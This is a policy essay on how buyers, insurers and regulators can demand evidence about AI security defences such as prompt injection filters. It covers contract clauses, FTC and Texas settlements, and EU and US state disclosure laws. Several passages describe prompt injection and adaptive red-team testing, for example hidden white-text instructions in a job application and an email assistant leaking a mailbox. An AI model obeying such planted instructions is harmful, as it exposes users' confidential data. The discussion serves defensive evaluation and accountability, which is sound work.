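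Buyers of conventional security products complain of this. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) draws on interviews with more than 100 business and security leaders, and the question on its cover is whether the field is a market for lemons. Hubback, who conducted interviews for the research, said that 90% of interviewees were buying technology that didn't do what vendors claimed, according to ArnoldIT's *Cyber Security* (2022). In eSecurity Planet's *Most Security Product Buyers Aren’t Getting Promised Results*, Hubback said buyers were "just buying and hoping". These are opinions from people who agreed to be interviewed, not measurements of products, and they predate AI agents. Bugged Life's *Cybersecurity trust deficit* reports a newer survey of 5,000 organisations, in which 95% lacked full trust in their security vendors. Sophos, which sells security products, backed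 that survey, and a sensible customer might never fully trust a vendor.

Venture in Security's *Cybersecurity is not a market for lemons* rejects the comparison with Akerlof's used-car market and calls security a market for "silver bullets", a phrase from the essay *The Market for Silver Bullets*. Akerlof's sellers know which cars are bad, whereas security vendors may not know whether their products work. That fits AI defences rather well, since the developers of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke probably believed the near-zero attack success rates they reported. If vendors don't know how good their products are, asking them to disclose what they know won't be enough, and buyers will have to ask for new tests.

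### Why strong vendors don't simply disclose

In theory the market could fix this by itself. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that good sellers will reveal their quality, and that this forces nearly everyone else to do the same. Suppose attackers break 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 45% of scenarios against five vendors' filters. If no vendor publishes its rate, buyers assume the average, 25%, so the vendors at 5% and 15% gain by publishing. The remaining three average 35%, so the vendor at 25% publishes next, and then the one at 35%. Only the worst vendor stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its filter is the worst.

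The argument holds only if buyers can check the figures, compare them, and assume the worst when a vendor doesn't publish them. All three are doubtful here. NSS Labs, which sells testing, says that vendors with strong products have no consistent way to prove it. Honest figures can also look bad, as Hedgerow's 15% of scenarios broken would beside a rival's "99.5% blocked" from a static test. A vendor may also publish nothing because it never ran the test. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, published in 2021, senders with poor results often withheld them, and receivers didn't mark them down enough for it.

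### Before signing

Large customers usually start with a questionnaire. A useful question is "How many attempts did your attacker have per scenario?" rather than "Do you protect against prompt injection?", to which every vendor will answer yes. The answers are more useful if the contract incorporates them, so that a false answer is a breach.

A customer can also refuse to consider any bid that lacks an evaluation card, and say in advance how it will score blanks. It will assume that a determined attacker succeeds if there is no adaptive test, and that the defence adds nothing if there is no null arm. Grossman and Milgrom's argument holds only if buyers are suspicious of missing results in this way. When they are, a vendor with decent results loses money by keeping them private.

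The customer next tests the filter on its own traffic. The filter can run for a month without blocking anything, recording what it would have blocked. If it flags 120 of 10,000 harmless emails, the false positive rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 1.4%, so a vendor's advertised 0.3% doesn't hold for this customer's mail.

Real attacks will be too rare in a month of email to measure how well the filter stops them, so the customer has to plant some in a copy of the system that can't do damage. Say it plants 60 injections and runs each with the filter off and on. If 24 work with the filter off and only six, all among those 24, work with it on, the filter's benefit is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 42. That is precise enough for a purchasing decision. The test is still static, though, so a customer with a lot to lose should also hire someone to adapt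 attacks to the filter. Some vendors' licence terms restrict testing or publishing results, so the customer should first get written permission for both.

### A clause that can fail

A warranty is a promise with a consequence attached. For Hedgerow, a useful one might read:

> Larch will test Hedgerow 2.3 at the threshold the customer uses, on 120 scenarios that the vendor has not seen. The attacker will have Hedgerow's technical description and 50 attempts per scenario, and will see the assistant's reply each time. A scenario is broken if any planted confidential text reaches the attacker, in any form. Hedgerow passes if the attacker breaks no more than 24 scenarios and Hedgerow blocks no more than 50 of 10,000 harmless emails drawn at random from the customer's mail. Larch will repeat the test every year and after any change to Hedgerow or to the assistant's model. The customer may publish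 the results. If Hedgerow fails, the vendor has 30 days to fix it and pay for a retest. If it fails again, the customer may end the contract and recover the fees it has paid since the last pass.

The limit of 24 allows for chance variation. Hedgerow's own test put the true rate at about 15%, or 18 scenarios in 120. A product with that true rate would fail a limit of 18 more than 40% of the time, but a limit of 24 only about 5% of the time. A product with a true rate of 30% would pass the limit of 24 only about 1% of the time. These probabilities assume that the scenarios are independent.

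If the vendor's lawyers shorten all this to "Hedgerow stops at least 90% of prompt injection attacks", the vendor could keep that promise with a filter that does nothing, because 94% of the injections in Hedgerow's static test failed with the filter switched off. The vendor could also choose the attacks, count a warning as a stop, or meet the target by blocking half the customer's mail. A promise of "industry-standard protection" is worse, because no test could show that the vendor had failed to provide it.

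Most existing warranties for security products are modest. *Cyber warranties* analyses 15 of them and concludes that they transfer little risk to the vendor but make vendors disclose some of what their products can't do. The exclusions are worth reading even for a customer who never expects to claim, because a vendor that excludes attachments, for example, probably expects trouble with them.

### Tests, notice and remedies after signing

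Buyers can base the rest of the contract on a public clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the US government, introduced it on 19 October 2026 for contracts to buy language models and products built on them. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends the clause as a starting point for private buyers and describes the main rights it grants.

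The GSA's AI contract clause lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its staff use it, and requires the contractor to make best efforts to provide the tools. Testing the system in use matters because a separate demonstration version may lack its filters or have better ones. The clause also overrides conflicting click-through terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so a vendor's usage policy shouldn't be able to block a government test.

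If the contractor finds that a material change has weakened the model's guardrails, it must notify the government within seven days and describe how it evaluated the change and what harm it found. A customer would want to hear about changes like the rise in successful injections between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in Anthropic's coding test. But the seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, so the notice may come well after the change.

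Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the customer try the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. When another company controls the model, the contractor need only pass on any notice of the change within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access. Zava points out that an evaluation window is useless to a customer that has no tests of its own ready to run. Testing tools can also be withdrawn, sometimes at the same time as a model. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 to retire on 30 November 2026, with 61 days' notice, and OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard to shut down the same day.

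*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can suspend use of a model at any time. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the order's value. Private customers may do better with remedies that depend on a failed test rather than a security breach, because after a breach the two sides can argue for years about whether the filter, the model or an employee was to blame.

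### What governments ask for

The US government is probably the customer best placed to demand evidence about security, but so far it has mostly demanded evidence about bias and accuracy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo from December 2025, requires agencies to request a model, system or data card whenever they invite bids for a language model. Agencies that want more may ask for the results of bias tests, accuracy scores and red-teaming for biased output. The list doesn't mention jailbreaks or prompt injection. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The memo does allow agencies to use the disclosures more broadly when they compare bids, so an agency could score the security section of a system card if it said so beforehand. The memo lapses after two years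 unless the budget office extends it.

An earlier memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), is closer to what a buyer of defences needs. It tells agencies to seek tests in conditions close to real use, where practicable, and strongly encourages performance-based contracts, so that agencies can check vendors' claims before they award the work. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, where the attackers are likely to be most capable.

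GSA's clause covers automated tests of bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", so an agency could include a prompt injection test. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June draft would let GSA test without warning and keep its benchmarks secret unless it used the results against the contractor. Secret benchmarks make it harder for a vendor to train on the test.

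Even the federal government had to negotiate its terms. GSA's first draft, in March, would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI for any lawful purpose. After industry objected, the June version dropped the licence, exempted trade secrets, and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement still objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors build on someone else's model and can't compel its developer to disclose anything, and asked GSA not to hold contractors liable when a developer refuses.

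The coalition represents sellers, but the problem it raises is real. A reseller can promise that at most 15% of scenarios will be broken, but a laboratory can change that rate overnight. The customer therefore needs either a contract with the laboratory or a reseller willing to bear the risk and charge for it.

British rules, last revised in early 2025, require less. The government's procurement note on AI, PPN 017, gives departments optional questions about how bidders use AI, including whether they used it to write the bid. The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI calls for security testing before release and recommends independent testers, but it is voluntary and doesn't set a format for the results.

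### Banks, insurers and buying groups

Large banks have bargaining power because of what they spend and, in the European Union, because of the law. Since January 2025 the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts for critical technology services to include rights of inspection and audit, and vendors must cooperate when a bank carries out certain advanced attack tests. Because every bank must ask for these terms, a vendor can't easily refuse them. The act doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so smaller customers learn little from them.

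Insurers have a different motive, because they pay when a defence fails. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. The insurer Travelers enforced this requirement in 2022 by asking an American court to cancel a manufacturer's policy, alleging that the firm had misstated its use of multifactor authentication. The firm agreed to the cancellation.

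Insurers could ask for an evaluation card in the same way, but they set prices from past claims, and few companies have reported how much money they lost to prompt injection. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers cover for AI agents and ties that cover to its own standard, which includes regular adversarial testing. Until insurers have more claims data, they will partly be guessing when they set a discount for a well-tested filter.

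Buyers with less bargaining power can question vendors jointly. American universities share a vendor questionnaire called HECVAT, and the fourth version, released in 2025, added questions about AI. A vendor can complete it once and send the same answers to hundreds of universities, so refusing would save only a few hours' work and would risk losing many customers.

### False statements to the US government

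Under the False Claims Act, a vendor that knowingly submits a false or misleading claim for payment to the federal government is liable, usually for three times the government's loss plus penalties. The Justice Department has applied the act to cybersecurity since 2021, and collected $52 million in nine such settlements in fiscal 2025, according to Data Protection Report's *The DOJ’s Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026). That was less than 1% of the $6.8 billion it recovered under the act that year.

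In June 2026 LOGZONE, an Alabama company that provides logistics for the Navy, agreed to pay $507,144 in a False Claims Act settlement. It had assessed its own compliance with a federal security standard and given itself 110, the highest score on a scale that goes down to −203. Government auditors checked in 2024 and arrived at a negative score, more than 110 points lower, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Few self-reported security figures have been independently checked so directly.

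Hogan Lovells (2026) notes that a company can be liable under the False Claims Act without a security breach, because the Department of Justice bases these cases on the contract. Most cases begin with a private whistleblower, who receives part of the money. For AI defences, that could be a red-teamer who knows about the bad test runs a vendor left out. Honest mistakes don't count, however. Mondaq's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory* quotes a senior official's advice that the cases concern knowing misrepresentation.

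None of these settlements concerned a claim about an AI defence, and such a case would face two difficulties. The statement must be definite enough to be false, as "no more than 24 of 120 scenarios" is and "ironclad protection" probably isn't. It must also be material, meaning it mattered to the government's decision to pay. The December 2025 memo tells agencies to label its own requirements as material, but those are about bias and accuracy. An agency that cares about prompt injection would have to write a limit on it into the contract and label that as material too. Even then, a true but carefully chosen figure would be much harder to pursue than an invented one.

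### What small buyers can do

A firm with 20 employees can't rewrite a laboratory's terms, but it can plant a few dozen harmless injections during a free trial, pay monthly instead of signing for three years, and ask the vendor for its false positive rate. It is useful to know if the salesperson has never heard of a false positive rate. The firm can also follow Zava's suggestion and look up the retirement date of every model it depends on, which takes an afternoon.

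Small firms can also share the cost of a test. Larch charged $60,000 to test Hedgerow, so forty customers could commission a similar test for $1,500 each, and the results would belong to them rather than to the vendor. A trade association could organise it, though every firm will be tempted to wait for the others to pay, since a published result is free to read.

The easiest protection for buyers is to depend less on the security claim. For example, an assistant that can read email but can't send any will do limited damage when its filter fails, whether the true failure rate is 1% or 30%.

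### Whether vendors now publish more

There is little sign yet that buyers have changed what vendors publish about attacks. GSA's clause is less than two months old. The December 2025 memo asks for system cards, which the leading laboratories were already publishing. OpenAI released more prompt injection figures in August 2026 than it had with GPT-5.2, but the memo did not require them, and competition with Anthropic explains the release at least as well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all want government business, yet VentureBeat found large differences in what they disclosed at the start of 2026.

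By late 2027 it may be possible to check whether GSA's clause has changed what vendors report. Someone could count how many vendors published an adaptive test, a null arm and a false positive rate before and after the clause, and compare those that sell to the US government with those that don't.

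## What regulators can enforce

Buyers have to bargain for evidence about a defence, but governments can use the law to punish companies that mislead people and to require whole classes of companies to disclose certain facts in advance, whether or not they advertise. The power to punish covers almost any product claim, but no regulator appears to have used it against a claimed attack success rate. The disclosure laws are newer, and most concern catastrophes or sensitive uses such as hiring, so they require little disclosure about an ordinary prompt injection filter.

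### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy that the FTC attached to a 1984 decision, an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before publishing it. A vendor that advertises a 1% attack success rate and tests its filter only afterwards has broken the law, even if the test confirms the figure. The FTC may then decide not to sue.

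How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have at least the tests that the advertisement describes.

Suppose the maker of Hedgerow, the invented email filter, advertises its static test result as "stops 99.5% of prompt injection attacks". A customer could reasonably conclude that the filter is responsible for stopping those attacks and that real attackers would fail about as often. The vendor's tests contradict both conclusions, because most of the injections also failed with the filter off, and adaptive attacks succeeded more often. It would be much safer to write that 2 of 400 published injections succeeded with Hedgerow on and 24 with it off.

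Research on adaptive attacks could matter in court as evidence of what experts consider reasonable. The FTC could call researchers to testify that a static test can't support a claim about determined attackers, and the vendor could call others to testify that many published papers still rely on static tests. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing. A court might eventually use NIST's guidance on benchmark tests as a standard.

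### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv sells AI-powered scanners that check people for weapons as they walk into schools, stadiums and hospitals. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which was used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. The school could have fewer missed knives or fewer false alarms, but Evolv had advertised both. A filter vendor makes the same kind of claim if it reports a detection rate measured at one threshold and a false positive rate measured at another.

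The FTC also objected to Evolv calling an outside tester "a trusted, fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv had helped to design the experiment, worked with the tester to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the tester's conferences, all without telling customers. An AI laboratory can pay for a test and still call it independent, but it would risk a similar charge if it edited the results without disclosing it.

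Evolv settled without admitting the allegations, and a court approved the order on 5 December 2024. The order, set out in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about weapons detection, false alarm rates, test results or any other important feature without "competent and reliable evidence". It defines this as evidence that qualified people produced objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate.

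Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts. Schools that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023 had 60 days to decide, unless they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. Presumably the FTC thought the excluded schools had been able to see how well the product worked.

Evolv paid no fine or refunds. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC can't obtain refunds through the kind of lawsuit it brought here. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that releasing schools from future payments amounted to a refund, while Ferguson thought it was barely within the agency's authority. Evolv said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv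 announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024).

Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* suggests that many customers agreed. One Utah school district told KSL it had seen a strong correlation between installing the scanners and a drop in weapons on campus. Without a comparison with similar schools that had no scanners, nobody can tell whether the scanners caused the drop.

### Workado's 98% accuracy

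Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts and put it online. The 98.3% was their result on academic text. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing, but never tested it on such text. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written samples.

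When the FTC announced the case, it described 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text, and one of its directors said the product "did no better than a coin toss". This confuses accuracy with the detection rate, which is the share of AI-written text the tool caught. If half the samples were AI-written, and the 53.2% detection rate and 74.5% accuracy come from the same test, the tool must have correctly cleared about 96% of the human writing, because (53.2 + 95.8) ÷ 2 = 74.5, while a coin toss would have cleared half. Workado's claim was still far from the truth.

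The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Workado, issued in August 2025, will normally last 20 years. Each time Workado makes a claim about how well it detects AI content, it must have competent and reliable evidence that is recent enough to support the claim. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* takes this to mean that Workado must repeat its tests as new AI models appear. The company must keep its test data, its reasons for choosing that data, its statistical analyses and a record of how it kept training and test data apart. It must also keep any test that contradicts a claim until five years after it last made that claim. If the FTC asks for records, Workado has ten days to produce them.

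The public sees none of these records. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish how well its tools work. The FTC declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims enough. The FTC's earlier summary, *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), described a duty to post a statement about the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim, but the final order doesn't include it. Workado had to email its subscribers about the settlement but paid nothing, although each future violation could cost it up to $53,088.

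### Pieces and its error rate

Texas obtained more public disclosure from Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is something false that the model has made up. By the rule of three, supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe hallucinations. A hospital would also need to know what counted as severe and who had checked the summaries.

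In September 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that the AI company Pieces had made inaccurate claims about its AI that might have deceived hospitals, four of which had given Pieces their patients' data. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* sets out the terms. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its AI's output, it must either explain what the metric means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations and harmful uses.

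Pieces paid no money in its settlement with the Texas Attorney General (Orrick, *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement*, 2024). The company denies wrongdoing and says it stated its error rate accurately (Legal Newsline, *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*).

### The three settlements and an attack success rate

If Hedgerow's maker had to follow each of these settlements, its 99.5% claim would run into different problems:

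| Settlement | Main duty | Effect on the claim that Hedgerow "stops 99.5%" of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Have adequate evidence for claims about detection, false alarms and test results | The vendor would have to drop "stops", because its own test shows that most of these attacks fail anyway. |
| Workado | Have recent evidence each time it makes the claim, and keep contrary results | The vendor would have to check the claim again after an update or a new kind of attack, and keep the adaptive test for the FTC. |
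| Pieces | Publish the metric's definition and method, or hire an auditor | The vendor would have to explain that it replayed 400 published injections, and what it counted as success. |

None of the three would clearly require the vendor to publish a confidence interval, the success rate without the filter, or the false positive rate. The auditor option in the Pieces settlement is also weak, because customers might learn only that an auditor had approved the number. But the Pieces and Workado duties would work well together against selective reporting, because customers would see how the vendor ran the test it advertised, and the regulator could ask for the tests the vendor left out.

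Anthropic's written claim about Claude Code's auto mode would probably meet these terms, because it reported the result of one test, the number of runs and the definition of success. Shihipar's suggested title, "defeating the lethal trifecta", would be harder to defend if the FTC treated an employee's post as advertising, which it sometimes does.

### Investors and competitors

Securities law protects people who invest in a company rather than those who buy its products. In April 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed users' purchases, when workers overseas were completing them by hand and the true automation rate was effectively zero. Each of the two criminal charges carries up to 20 years in prison.

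A start-up that invents an attack success rate for a pitch to investors could face similar charges, even if no customer sees the figure. But prosecutors have to prove that the founder meant to deceive, so one who honestly believed a flattering result from a static test wouldn't be guilty of fraud.

A US law called the Lanham Act lets companies, but not customers, sue for false advertising by a rival. If the rival advertises that tests prove its superiority, the company can win by showing that the tests were too unreliable to support that claim. This would suit filter vendors, who have the money and expertise to examine each other's benchmarks.

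### Disclosure in advance

All these rules apply only once a company has made a claim. Five newer sets of duties apply even to a company that would rather say nothing:

| Law | Who must comply | What they must disclose | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure | Levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, in the instructions for use | Usually the provider itself; national authorities can investigate | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
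| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models | Test documentation for the AI Office; in some cases a public summary | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of most hardware and software sold in the EU | Vulnerabilities they have fixed, and security information for users | Usually the maker itself; national authorities can investigate | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
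| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Nobody in advance; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in revenue | Much the same as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

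For the European laws, the maximum is generally whichever of the two amounts is higher.

### European law

The AI Act dates from 2024 and takes effect in stages, the last in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. The delay was partly meant to give standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that companies will use to comply.

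Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems will have to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose, and to resist attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. If a system ranks job applications, for example, an applicant could hide an instruction in white text telling it to rank them first. The provider will have to tell employers, but not applicants, what level of robustness and cybersecurity it tested and what level to expect. But the act doesn't say how to express that level, so one provider might give an attack success rate with a confidence interval and another might say only that its system passed adversarial testing.

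An email assistant or a coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system, so these duties wouldn't cover auto mode in ordinary use. The developers of the underlying models have separate duties if a model poses what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025 these developers have had to carry out and document adversarial tests. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

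A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, including random samples of test inputs and outputs. They promise safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, and they promise to test each model by trying as hard as a realistic attacker would to get dangerous help from it. No other rule in the table comes as close to requiring tests with an adaptive attacker, though the code sets no minimum number of attempts.

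The code gives the public much less information. Signatories publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The code also concentrates on weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control and mass manipulation, which are larger in scale than a prompt injection that makes an assistant leak one company's email.

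The Cyber Resilience Act is more promising against everyday attacks because it covers ordinary software, though generally not services that run purely online. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. From 11 December 2027, they may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must test security regularly and publish details of the vulnerabilities they fix.

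It is unclear how this act will treat prompt injection. Every current model can be tricked some of the time, so a strict reading of "known exploitable vulnerability" would ban every AI agent. Regulators are unlikely to adopt that reading. Under a loose reading, a maker could say that the product was working as designed, which is what Anthropic told Rehberger about auto mode.

### California and New York

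California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers may redact details to protect security or trade secrets, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

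The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A laboratory could violate this ban by writing that its classifier blocks 99% of attempts to get help with biological weapons, knowing that it tested only one technique. If it had tested many techniques and honestly misjudged how strong they were, it would probably not be in violation, because the act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The FTC's rule on evidence is stricter here, because good faith is no defence for an advertiser that never had a reasonable basis for its claim.

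New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in early 2026 to follow California's act closely, including its rule on false statements. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Both acts could cover a claim about jailbreaks that get a model to help with weapons, but they wouldn't normally cover a claim about prompt injection unless the attack could cause a disaster. A developer could publish a fully compliant transparency report in both states without mentioning whether its email assistant follows instructions in emails from strangers.

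### Where enforcement falls short

The FTC and Texas settlements bind only the three companies that signed them. None admitted the allegations, and no court decided whether their evidence was good enough, so another vendor can still argue that its static test is adequate. Penalties are also light. A company usually pays the FTC no fine for a first deceptive claim, so it may keep the sales from the claim and only have to stop making it.

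No rule specifies how adaptive a test must be. A regulator would have to rely on expert witnesses to argue that the attacker in a company's test was too weak, and companies can't look up how many attempts to allow the attacker. European standards could fill this gap, although a fixed number of attempts would soon be out of date.

Vague praise is mostly lawful. The FTC's policy on deception (1983) says the agency generally won't pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. "Ironclad protection" may fall under that exception. OpenAI's statement that one model is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than another probably doesn't, because the comparison can be tested. But OpenAI could support that statement without publishing a number. A vendor that publishes exact figures therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that makes claims without numbers.

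Many AI defences are sold to businesses, and consumer law protects businesses less than individuals. The FTC can act for business customers, as it did for schools in the Evolv case, but it judges a claim by how its intended audience would understand it, and a bank's security team should know to ask about the attacker. In Texas, a business with assets of $25 million or more can't sue under the consumer law that the attorney general used against Pieces. In the EU, the main directive on misleading advertising to consumers doesn't protect businesses.

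In the United States, companies can also challenge disclosure laws as compelled speech. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, governments can usually require advertisers to include plain facts about what they sell. But in 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, formerly Twitter, against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A count of successful attacks is much closer to a plain fact than those reports are, but a vendor could still reasonably object to having to publish a figure that depends on the state's choice of attacker and judge.

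The FTC's earlier AI work mostly dealt with deceptive claims about what products can do, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes. Its attention has since moved to what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI, on which it proposed a policy statement on 1 July 2026. The FTC (2026) argues that a company may be deceiving customers if it distorts its AI's output for ideological ends without telling them, and that federal law may override state laws that require such changes.

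A policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), and the FTC's proposed statement on AI doesn't change the duty to have evidence for a claim before advertising it. It does suggest where the agency will spend its time. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) urges the FTC to withdraw the statement and focus on protecting consumers.

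The FTC's proposal could have the useful side effect of making companies disclose at least one drawback of their defences. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) describes the FTC's argument that users expect the most accurate response possible, and that secretly altering it is deceptive whatever the motive. Read literally, this argument would cover a safeguard that passes a user's question to a weaker model without saying so, although nothing suggests that the FTC had this in mind.

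### Should disclosure be compulsory?

One argument for compulsory disclosure is that voluntary disclosure fails, because vendors with poor results stay silent and buyers don't penalise them enough for it. If every vendor had to publish the same few figures, buyers could compare products without guessing why a figure is missing. Another argument is that attacks also hurt people who had no part in buying the product. When an assistant leaks a mailbox, for example, it exposes everyone who ever wrote to the mailbox's owner.

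Evidence from other fields is mixed. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene improved and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about a fifth. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and found no such health benefit. They attributed the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak that had inflated admissions before grading began.

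New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that surgeons and hospitals responded by avoiding the sickest patients, which made their figures look better and left those patients worse off. A vendor that had to publish an attack success rate could similarly improve its figure by choosing a weak attacker. The law would therefore have to prescribe the attacker as well as the figure, but a prescribed attacker soon becomes a static test that vendors train against.

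Opponents also object to the cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only postponed the problem. A large laboratory could publish more of what it already measures at almost no cost, but a firm with five employees might have to pay for its first adaptive test.

A narrower rule would apply only to companies that choose to publish a figure. US investment advisers already follow such a rule. If an adviser advertises returns before fees, it must show returns after fees just as prominently, and for most portfolios it must give results over one, five and ten years so it can't pick a lucky period. A similar rule for AI defences would require anyone who advertises an attack success rate to also state the number of scenarios and attempts, what the attacker knew, the rate without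 the defence, and the false positive rate.

This rule would roughly extend the Pieces settlement to everyone, without the auditor option. It wouldn't by itself force anyone to run a test, and courts would probably accept it more readily because it applies to advertising that companies choose to publish. But vendors could avoid it by deleting their numbers and calling the product "ironclad". A legislature could close that loophole for the largest developers by making them include the figures in the reports that California and New York already require. Small vendors could still use the loophole, so their customers would have to ask for the figures.
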